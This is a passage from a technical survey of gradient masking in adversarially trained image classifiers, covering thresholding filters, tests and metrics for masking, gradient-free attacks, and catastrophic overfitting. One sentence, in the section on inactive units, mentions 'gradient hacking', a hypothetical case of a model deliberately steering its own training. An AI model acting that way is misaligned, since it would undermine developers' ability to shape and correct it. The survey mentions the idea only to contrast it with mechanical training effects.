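Mądry and colleagues originally used PGD to test their MNIST network against ℓ2 changes as well, and reported significant resistance, with good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Later researchers found that gradient-free attacks did far better, and that the network was no more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes than an undefended one, or even less so.

Tramèr and Boneh compared four networks on 1,000 test images. They ran ℓ2 PGD and their own ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, a variant of PGD that changes only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step. Both attacks ran for 100 steps from 40 starting points. The Boundary Attack (for ℓ2) and the Pointwise Attack (for ℓ1) use only the network's final decisions. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the "all" columns count an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in that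 norm.

| Training | ℓ2 PGD | Boundary Attack | All ℓ2 | SLIDE | Pointwise Attack | All ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| ℓ2 attack | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| ℓ1 attack | 53.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 |

The gradient attacks are stronger than the gradient-free ones against three of the four networks, as expected, because they use more information. They are weaker only against the network trained on ℓ∞ examples. There, ℓ2 PGD missed adversarial examples for about two thirds of the images, and the combined results are close to those of the undefended network.

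The ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner did no better than PGD, leaving accuracy at 78.4%. Taking gradients from the logits, which had defeated defensive distillation, doesn't help here because the gradient disappears in the first layer.

Tramèr and Boneh considered it unfair to call the network's weakness overfitting, as some researchers had, because the network does resist ℓ∞ changes, which is what its designers trained it to do. They also argued that some loss of robustness in other norms may be unavoidable, and proved it for an artificial dataset. Each example in the dataset has a class of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the class, and many weak features that are normally distributed around η times the class. An ℓ∞ change of 2η can make all the weak features look like those of the other class, and an ℓ1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature.

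An example of class +1 after this ℓ∞ attack and one of class −1 after this ℓ1 attack both have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. No classifier can tell them apart, so it must get one of them wrong. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%. Real images are more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the proof covers them. The argument also concerns only which adversarial examples exist, and would hold even if every attack found them. It therefore doesn't explain why PGD failed, as the thresholding filters do.

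### Why training on ℓ2 examples did not mask the gradient

The network trained on ℓ2 examples kept 71.8% accuracy under all ℓ2 attacks, so its robustness appears to be real. Yet it did slightly worse under ℓ2 PGD than the masked network (74.7% accuracy against 78.1%), which surprised Tramèr and Boneh. The result suggests that thresholding filters would have produced a lower training loss, and that the network had reached what they call a suboptimal local minimum, which generalises much better to other attacks.

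The evidence for this advantage is mixed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports almost equal corresponding figures, 69.2% for the network trained on ℓ2 examples and 68.8% for the one trained on ℓ∞ examples. Tramèr and Boneh also write that the masked network reached a lower training loss under ℓ1 attacks than the network trained on those attacks. But in their test results, the masked network was less accurate under SLIDE than the ℓ1-trained network (66.9% compared with 78.6%).

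Training on ℓ2 examples didn't lead to masking, whether or not masking would have lowered the training loss. The network trained on ℓ∞ examples masked its ℓ2 and ℓ1 gradients as a side effect, since it wasn't trained on ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. This differs from one-step training, where weakening the attack directly lowered the loss. Tramèr and Boneh did find masking that benefited training when they trained networks against all three norms at once. They took this as evidence that networks can learn to mask gradients even when trained against strong multi-step attacks.

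### Small gradients as a rival explanation

In an earlier study, Li and colleagues had attributed the failure of gradient attacks to the size of the gradients, which are much smaller in the adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues, relatedly, that adversarial training flattens the loss around each natural image, so that attacks explore the surrounding region inefficiently. It proposes an attack based on second derivatives.

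Tramèr and Boneh objected that small gradients can't explain why gradient attacks appear to work so well in the ℓ∞ norm. For a given network, the gradient at the starting image is the same whichever norm the attack uses, so if small gradients made attacks fail in other norms, ℓ∞ attacks should fail too.

PGD's update rule is another reason to doubt that gradient size alone matters. The ℓ∞ version uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its length. Making every entry a thousand times smaller would therefore leave each step unchanged, unless the computer rounded the entries to zero. The steps do change when the gradient is small because the thresholding filters contribute nothing to it, since its direction then depends on the wrong filters.

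Attacks based on second derivatives found many adversarial examples that gradient descent had missed, but this doesn't show that a small gradient caused gradient descent to miss them. In the flat part of a ReLU, the second derivative is zero too, so it can't reveal an inactive filter. The attack in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* also uses random vectors to approximate its direction, and this randomness might help it reach points where more filters are active.

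### Inactive units and the parameter gradient

Training can adjust a thresholding filter even though an attacker gets no gradient from it at most pixels. For a unit with output z = ReLU(wx + b), let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to z, and let h be 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂x = g · w · h

∂L/∂w = g · x · h

∂L/∂b = g · h

The first line is the unit's contribution to the input gradient, and the other two are part of the parameter gradient. When the unit is inactive, h is 0, so all three are zero. If a unit is inactive on every training image, including the perturbed ones, its parameter gradient is always zero, and following that gradient never changes its weight or bias. Such a unit is often called dead. It can become active again only through another change, such as a rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step or, in a later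 layer, a change in the units that feed it.

The thresholding filters in the MNIST network are active on the pen strokes, so they aren't dead. A convolutional filter uses the same weight and bias at every position, and its parameter gradient is the sum over all positions. For example, the filter with w = 0.6 and b = −0.18 turns three pixels with values 0, 0 and 1 into outputs of 0, 0 and 0.42. It contributes (0, 0, 0.6g) to the input gradient, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the third output, so an attacker learns nothing from it about the first two pixels. But the derivatives with respect to the weight and the bias are both g, so training can still adjust the filter.

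The same equations suggest how the thresholds came to match the training budget. Suppose that early in training the filter has a bias of −0.12, and so a threshold of 0.2. An ℓ∞ attack raises a background pixel to 0.3, and the filter outputs 0.06. If this output increases the loss, g is positive, and so are the derivatives with respect to the weight (0.3g) and the bias (g). A training step lowers both, which raises the threshold. Once the threshold reaches 0.3, attacked background pixels no longer activate the filter or contribute to its parameter gradient, so they no longer raise the threshold. Two of the three filters Tramèr and Boneh measured have a threshold of 0.3, the largest change the training attack could make.

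This process differs from "gradient hacking" because it doesn't require the network to have aims. The Alignment Forum post *Gradient hacking* describes gradient hacking as a hypothetical case in which a model with its own objective deliberately influences how training changes it.

### Other norms and other datasets

Maini and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST and extended it to CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network on PGD examples in each norm. The MNIST networks had the same architecture as that of Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 budgets were 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

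| Data and training norm | ℓ2 PGD | Boundary Attack | ℓ1 PGD | Pointwise Attack (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 68.8 | 18.2 | 61.8 | 5.3 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 69.2 | 81.4 | 51.1 | 83.3 |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 38.7 | 62.1 | 74.6 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 59.0 | 65.5 | 16.5 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 62.1 | 67.9 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 28.9 | 2.3 | 69.1 | 8.4 |

The MNIST results match those of Tramèr and Boneh. Decision-based attacks beat PGD only on the network trained on ℓ∞ examples. That network also had filters with a single non-zero weight, while the networks trained on ℓ2 and ℓ1 examples had none.

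Maini and colleagues also examined networks trained against several norms at once. Networks with thresholding filters were often vulnerable to decision-based attacks, but the number of filters had no consistent relation to the presence of masking. One network could have more such filters than another and still resist these attacks better. This is understandable, since a count leaves out where the thresholds lie and how strongly later layers use each filter's output.

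The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network shows no sign of masking in the other norms. It is weak against ℓ1 changes, but ℓ1 PGD exposes this weakness better than the Pointwise Attack does. Tramèr and Boneh also found SLIDE stronger than the Pointwise Attack on their own ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network (19.4% accuracy compared with 52.7%). Masking is probably absent because colour photographs contain pixels of every brightness. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.3 separates nearly all background pixels from nearly all stroke pixels, even after an attack, but no single threshold does this for a photograph.

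The CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ1 examples does have masked gradients. It kept 69.1% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its training but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. Maini and colleagues examined filters only in their MNIST networks, so they offer no evidence that thresholding is responsible. The ℓ2 results suggest another cause, because the gradient was still useful to an attack that followed it differently. ℓ2 PGD left the network with 28.9% accuracy, but DDN, another gradient-based attack, reduced it to 0.1%.

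Training on ℓ1 examples doesn't always lead to gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on SLIDE examples with a smaller ℓ1 budget of about 7.8, and it kept 66.2% accuracy under all their ℓ1 attacks, including the Pointwise Attack. When they first changed a fixed share of the pixel values at each attack step, the network overfitted to that attack and didn't become robust in general. Choosing the share at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20%, solved the problem. They also doubled the steps from 10 to 20 because the shorter attack was too weak. Maini and colleagues randomised their attack as well, but over a much narrower range of 5 to 20 of the 3,072 values in an image. The two experiments also differ in budget and architecture, so we can't tell which difference prevented the masking.

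## 2018–2022: Tests and measurements that separate masking from robustness

The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues seemed to resist ℓ2 changes until researchers attacked it without using gradients. Comparing gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones is one of five tests for masking that Athalye and colleagues listed in their 2018 audit. Each test checks for a result that a properly working gradient attack should not produce. Such a result means the attack is missing adversarial examples, but a defence can pass all five tests and still mask its gradients.

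### The five warning signs

Gomes ran four of the five tests on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of them, with ℓ∞ budgets in units of 1/255. SPSA is a gradient-free attack. The "clipped" network was trained normally except for a cap on the size of its parameter gradients. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published variants of adversarial training.

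| Network | Unaltered | FGSM 8 | PGD 8 | SPSA 8 | AutoAttack 8 | FGSM 16 | PGD 16 | SPSA 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on PGD, ε = 8 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 |
| Trained on FGSM, ε = 8, collapsed | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Trained on FGSM, ε = 16 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
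| Clipped | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 66.0 |

Gomes judged the last five to be masking their gradients. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5 (1 for SPSA), which suggests that he tested on about 200 images (100 for SPSA), so differences of a few points mean little.

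The first warning sign of masking is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss. This sign works for networks with a bumpy loss but misses masking in networks trained on one-step attacks, which have much higher accuracy under FGSM than under PGD. Gomes therefore added a second sign, a large drop in accuracy between a one-step attack and a stronger one, although undefended networks also show such a drop.

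The first sign also depends on an attack's step size. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trained a small network on PGD examples to separate points on two parallel lines. FGSM moved the points to the boundary between the classes, while PGD left them closer to where they started. The researchers concluded, contrary to the audit, that PGD training does obfuscate gradients. However, the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step, also reached the boundary. Their version of PGD took steps in proportion to the gradient's size, which was almost zero near the data, whereas the other two attacks ignored the size. So the network had masked its gradient only against the version of PGD used to train it. The ℓ∞ PGD of Mądry and colleagues uses only the gradient's sign, so it avoids this problem.

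The second sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so this result means the white-box attack is faulty. The sign is useful for detecting defences that remove the gradient, and it revealed masking in the thresholding filters under ℓ2 attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks on each image as well as on average, because very few images should be vulnerable only to a gradient-free attack.

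This sign does not appear for the network trained on FGSM at ε = 16, because PGD fools the network on every image and SPSA can't do better. It would have been clear with FGSM as the white-box attack, since accuracy was 77.0% under FGSM and 1.0% under SPSA. The sign can also be absent for randomised defences, which Carlini and colleagues described in 2019 as the most common kind of model to defeat gradient-free attacks as well as gradient-based ones.

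The third sign is an attack that can't fool the network on every image even with an unlimited budget. Such an attack could replace the image with one from another class, so an adversarial example exists and any failure is due to the attack. This sign detects gradients that round to zero, since FGSM then returns its input unchanged however large the budget. But it misses most other masking. PGD with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to 0.0% on 24 of Gomes's 25 networks, including all but one of those he considered masked. The exception was Adversarial Interpolation, at 4.0%.

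The fourth sign is that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget. This test works only if adversarial examples are fairly common. With 100,000 points, the search has a 63% chance of finding one if they make up one point in 100,000, but a 1% chance if they make up one in 10 million. Random search is unlikely to reveal masking by thresholding filters under an ℓ2 budget, because a random change rarely pushes a pixel past its threshold.

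Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tried a more informed search on the MNIST network released by Mądry and colleagues. For each test image, they moved every other test image into the permitted region around it and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. This reduced accuracy to 90.6% at ε = 0.3, compared with 88.79% for the best white-box attack at the time. Mądry and colleagues had reported 93.2% for a single 40-step run of PGD. A tester who relied on that run alone might have suspected masking, because the search found more errors, but a stronger gradient attack removes the discrepancy.

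The fifth sign is that a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Any change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so accuracy should never rise with the budget and should eventually fall a long way. On the network trained at ε = 16, doubling the budget for FGSM raises accuracy from 77.0% to 88.5%. PGD doesn't show the sign on this network because accuracy under PGD is already zero. The sign is most useful for Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, which lost only 6.0 and 3.5 points under PGD when Gomes doubled the budget. The nine other published defences he tested lost between 26 and 34 points.

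### Estimating the gradient from the model's outputs

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat masking as one cause of a more general problem, which they call obscurity. They define it as the gap between a model's true worst-case loss L and the loss that a particular attack A achieves:

obscurity = L(θ) − L̂(θ, A)

The true loss is usually infeasible to compute, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the gap. If accuracy is 75% under one attack and 10% under another, the first attack missed adversarial examples for at least 65% of the images.

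As a stronger attack, the researchers used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a search method from 1992. It needs only the model's scores. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others, so that a negative margin is a mistake. SPSA draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, shifts every pixel at once by δ in that direction and then in the opposite direction, and measures how the margin differs:

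gᵢ = vᵢ · [ m(x + δvᵢ) − m(x − δvᵢ) ] / 2δ

It averages n such estimates and takes a step of size α to lower the margin:

x′ = Π( x − α · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n )

Π returns the image to the permitted region, as in PGD. The table applies this to the three-input classifier z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, where z is the margin for class +1.

| Direction v | Difference in z, divided by 2δ | Estimate g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
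| (1, 1, −1) | −2 | (−2, −2, 2) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −4 | (4, −4, −4) |
| Average | | (2, −3, 1) |

An estimate from a single random direction is poor, but the average over all directions is the exact gradient. An image has thousands of input values, so averaging over a practical number of directions gives only an approximation.

Because SPSA measures changes of a finite size, it can work where the derivative is zero. Suppose the classifier rounds each input to the nearest 0.1, as in the BPDA example. At the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), SPSA with δ = 0.1 still gives the estimates in the table, but with δ = 0.01 the rounding removes every change and the estimate is zero. SPSA has the same limitation with thresholding filters, where a shift of 0.1 is too small to detect that a dark pixel would change the classifier's answer once it passed 0.3.

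On ImageNet at ε = 2 on the 0–255 scale, JPEG compression kept 15% accuracy against adversarial examples transferred from undefended networks, but 0% against SPSA. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% to about 10% in the same comparison. Uesato and colleagues noted that SPSA might still have missed adversarial examples for PixelDefend, because every query has to run the slow purification step.

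They also tested a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. They considered this far from conclusive evidence that PGD was close to the best possible attack. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported a similar result for another adversarially trained network, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. On most images the two attacks ended with similar margins. In that test, SPSA used a batch of 8,192 at each of 40 steps, or more than 300,000 model evaluations per image.

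Agreement between the two attacks is less reassuring because SPSA can be weak. On the digit classifier that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing, SPSA missed adversarial examples for about half the images.

### Measuring the extent of masking

The warning signs give yes-or-no answers and require several attacks, some of them slow. Gomes looked for a cheaper number that would show how strongly a network masks its gradients. He compared five:

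- **Gradient norm:** the average ℓ2 length of the input gradient. Gomes expected masked networks to have longer gradients because their loss rises sharply near the image.
- **FGSM–PGD cosine similarity:** how closely FGSM's change to an image matches the direction of the change found by ten steps of PGD. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions.
- **PGD collinearity:** the average cosine similarity between the perturbations from consecutive steps of PGD. A low value means that the attack keeps having to correct its course.
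- **Linearisation error:** the relative difference between a logit's actual value after a perturbation and the value that the gradient predicts.
- **Robustness information:** the cosine similarity between a gradient at the image and one at the nearest point on the decision boundary. To find that point, Gomes used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a network.

The table gives the results for the same seven networks, with a budget of 8/255 where the metric needs one.

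| Network | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error | Robustness information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.206 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 4.03 | 0.447 |
| Trained on PGD, ε = 8 | 0.020 | 0.719 | 0.586 | 0.43 | 0.851 |
| Trained on FGSM, ε = 8, collapsed | 0.397 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 3.37 | 0.563 |
| Trained on FGSM, ε = 16 | 0.742 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 11.28 | 0.794 |
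| Clipped | 0.101 | 0.121 | 0.057 | 4.63 | 0.135 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.447 | 0.295 | 2.97 | 0.158 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.021 | 0.481 | 0.309 | 2.01 | 0.208 |

Gomes found that the FGSM–PGD cosine and PGD collinearity worked best. Across all 25 networks, both correlated strongly with the drop in accuracy from FGSM to PGD or AutoAttack. The cosine was between 0.65 and 0.77 for the nine published defences that showed no masking, and below 0.5 for Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. This is useful because PGD fools few images in those two networks, so accuracy under PGD alone doesn't reveal the masking.

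Gradient norm and linearisation error also correlated with the drop, but identified individual networks less consistently. Feature Scatter's gradient norm is about the same as the PGD-trained network's. Defensive distillation would be even harder to identify with this metric, since it masks the gradient by making it vanish. Robustness information did worst, giving the network trained on FGSM at ε = 16 almost as high a score as the PGD-trained one. Gomes suggested that the metric depends too heavily on how well DeepFool works on each network. It may also penalise robust networks, because their decision boundaries are further away.

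None of the metrics distinguishes a masked network from an undefended one. The undefended network has a cosine of 0.073, close to the values for the two networks trained on FGSM. Even an undefended network's gradient approximates its loss only near the image, but the loss rises so quickly that many attacks succeed anyway. A low cosine is therefore evidence of masking only in a network that appears robust. The values also vary between architectures, so the tester needs a robust network of the same architecture for comparison.

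### Injected noise that passes all five tests

Athalye and colleagues had warned that their signs might not cover every case of masking. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the signs this way. They re-examined the defence from one of them, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers:

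ṽ = v + α · η

Here v is the original value, η is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and α is the noise strength, which is learned during adversarial training. The designers had run all five tests and found no warning signs.

Popovic and colleagues attacked the defence on ImageNet with ten-step PGD, restarted five times, first with ordinary gradients and then with gradients averaged over repeated draws of the noise. They averaged 25 draws for ResNet-50, a convolutional network tested on 100 classes, and 5 for DeiT-S, a transformer tested on all 1,000. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 4/255 with noise in the weights and a single noise strength for each layer.

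| Network | Unaltered | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without noise | 78.1 | 50.9 | – |
| ResNet-50 with noise | 82.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| DeiT-S without noise | 65.0 | 27.2 | – |
| DeiT-S with noise | 68.8 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

Averaging showed that the noise had reduced robustness, though it had seemed to increase it. The researchers trained 16 noisy networks in all, with different budgets and placements of the noise. Each was more accurate than its noise-free counterpart under ordinary PGD and less accurate under averaged PGD. The researchers relied on the designers' results for the five tests and did not report rerunning the tests.

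The signs of masking come from comparing one attack with another, or the same attack at two budgets. Noise can weaken all of these attacks without changing which does best. The masking was also partial. Most of the networks' robustness came from adversarial training and remained under averaged attacks, so the attacks still succeeded on many images and behaved normally. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged attacks to the checklist, but don't claim this would make it complete.

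### Faults in the attack's own run

The tests described so far compare finished attacks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead look for faults during an attack. They identify six faults, each with an indicator that a program can check.

| Fault | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
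| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more on average very close to the image | Average over the randomness or over small random changes |
| Discarded success | The final point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The loss was still improving near the end | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Attack on the wrong model | The result fools a substitute but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
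| Dead end | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss it follows |

For the second indicator, the program measures the loss L₀ at the image and L₁ to L₁₀₀ at random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. It then computes the average relative difference, capped at 1:

V = min( (1/100) · Σ |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀| , 1 )

The fourth indicator uses L̂, the best loss reached so far. These attacks aim for a particular wrong class and minimise the loss, so L̂ never rises. The program measures how much of the improvement came in the last ten of n steps:

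D = |L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋₁₀| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 over the whole run and from 0.6 to 0.5 in the last ten steps, D is 0.1/1.5, or about 7%. This is above the 1% limit, so the attack should run for longer.

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe the third and sixth faults. The third is a programming mistake in four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), whose versions of PGD returned the last point even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This raises the measured robust accuracy even though the attack has already found an adversarial example.

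A winning entry in the 2017 NIPS competition illustrates the fifth fault. It passed each image through a second network, trained to remove adversarial changes, before classifying it. Its designers tested it with examples computed on the classifier alone, without computing the gradient through the second network. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy on ImageNet under such an attack. Because the second network was fully differentiable, they could also run ordinary PGD on the two networks together, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

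The sixth indicator can catch a thresholding filter. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, PGD raises only the wrong pixel even with no limit on the perturbation size, so the attack fails. The first two indicators miss this case because the gradient isn't zero and the loss changes smoothly near the image.

### Masking in networks trained for privacy

Training that isn't meant to defend against adversarial examples can also mask gradients. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a model reveals about any one of its training examples. Trainers often achieve it with DP-SGD, which limits the size of each parameter gradient to a value C, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ · C. Earlier researchers had reported that some DP-SGD settings also made networks more robust.

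Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested this claim on MNIST with two convolutional architectures. On one architecture, with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every image. These networks seemed robust, but the Boundary Attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 1, succeeded on 98.3% and 93.6% of images, compared with 19.1% for a network trained without privacy. PGD did not plateau on the other architecture.

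The researchers then chose three settings that produced especially clear masking. The table shows the ℓ2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to fool the network on every image, alongside the Boundary Attack's success rate at a budget of 1.

| Training | Change needed by Carlini and Wagner's attack | Boundary Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 1.20 | 19.1 |
| σ = 2, C = 5 | 1.34 | 95.3 |
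| σ = 2, C = 6 | 1.64 | 80.7 |
| σ = 2, C = 7 | 1.82 | 82.7 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack made the private networks look more robust than the ordinary one, but the Boundary Attack showed them to be much less robust. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget and eventually fooled the networks on every image, so the third warning sign was absent. However, several of its adversarial examples for the last network were completely black images, which suggests that it failed to find a small change.

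Most of the gradients in these three networks were zero, and the rest were extremely large. That would fit units that are inactive on most inputs and respond steeply when active, but measurements of gradients alone can't confirm it. Boenisch and colleagues blame an unfavourable combination of noise, high values of C and architecture. Limiting the gradients was not enough to cause masking in their experiments, where the Boundary Attack succeeded on only 17.0% of images with C = 10 and no noise. Yet Gomes's clipped network masked its gradients without added noise, so the cause may differ between networks.

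These networks were trained without any attack, so masking can't have lowered their training loss by weakening an attack, as it did in one-step adversarial training.

### An order for the tests

Pintor and colleagues first check that the gradient is usable and the loss is stable, because an attack is pointless otherwise. They then run the attack, look for faults in the run and repeat it if necessary. The other tests can follow. In the table, a failure means that the warning sign appeared.

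| | Test | What a failure establishes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the gradient and the loss close to a sample of images | Ordinary gradient attacks are unreliable, and the tester needs BPDA or averaging | The gradient may still point the wrong way |
| 2 | Attack the full defence until the loss stops improving, and keep the best point | The accuracy measured so far may be too high | The attack may have stopped at a local peak |
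| 3 | Remove the budget | The attack misses adversarial examples that certainly exist | It may still miss small changes |
| 4 | Double the budget | If accuracy rises, the attack is defective; if it barely falls, masking is likely | An attack can improve with the budget and still be weak |
| 5 | Compare results image by image with one-step, random, transferred and gradient-free attacks | The gradient attack missed an adversarial example for every image that only another attack fooled | All the attacks may share a weakness, as with injected noise |
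| 6 | Compare the FGSM–PGD cosine with that of a robust network of the same architecture | The gradient is a poor guide over the whole budget, which suggests masking if the network seems robust | PGD may be missing adversarial examples in other directions |

A failure in the third test, or on any image in the fifth, proves that the attack missed an adversarial example. One such image is weak evidence that the network masks its gradients in general. Feature Scatter shows how much the early tests can miss. PGD without a budget fools it on every image, and any advantage SPSA has over PGD could be due to chance. Doubling the budget and measuring the cosine give the first clear warnings. Feature Scatter's accuracy is 71.5% under FGSM but only 39.0% under AutoAttack.

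## 2018–2026: Training methods and proofs that prevent masking

Tests for masking examine a network after training, but other researchers have tried to prevent masking during training, mostly by keeping the loss nearly linear around each training image. Other work replaces attacks with proofs, many of which hold whether or not the network has a useful gradient. Much of the research on training concerns catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during one-step adversarial training but still withstands the one-step attack.

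### Fast training and sudden collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one-step training can produce a robust network after all. They start FGSM from a random point in the permitted region:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∂L/∂x at x + η) ), with each entry of η drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

The clip operation resets any entry beyond ±ε to that limit. R+FGSM, the earlier attack with a random step, moved every pixel by the same distance and then took a shorter gradient step. Over ten training runs on MNIST, networks trained on R+FGSM averaged 34.58% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Networks trained on the new version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

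The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. PGD takes 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

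The best one-step network came within five points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. However, most of the reported speedup came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes with the original code of Mądry and colleagues to 68.8 minutes on the same hardware.

The two rows with 0.00% are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term that Wong and colleagues introduced. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Around epoch 23 (the 23rd pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had reached the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described.

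Wong and colleagues suggested running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after every epoch and stopping training as soon as accuracy drops. With this early stopping, the network trained without a random start kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14%.

The random start only shifts the problem to larger perturbations. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and adding the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Even training on two-step PGD collapsed in some runs at 16/255.

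### Explanations of the collapse

Wong and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM without a random start changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so a network might become robust to those changes but not to smaller ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after increasing each pixel's change to the full ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety of this kind isn't necessary.

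They proposed instead that the random start helps because it shortens the change. With a random start, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/6ε )

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7.1/255. A shorter step stays closer to the image, where the gradient describes the loss better. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well as the version with one (45.35% versus 45.60%, both with early stopping).

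Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment to measure how well the gradient describes the loss. Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

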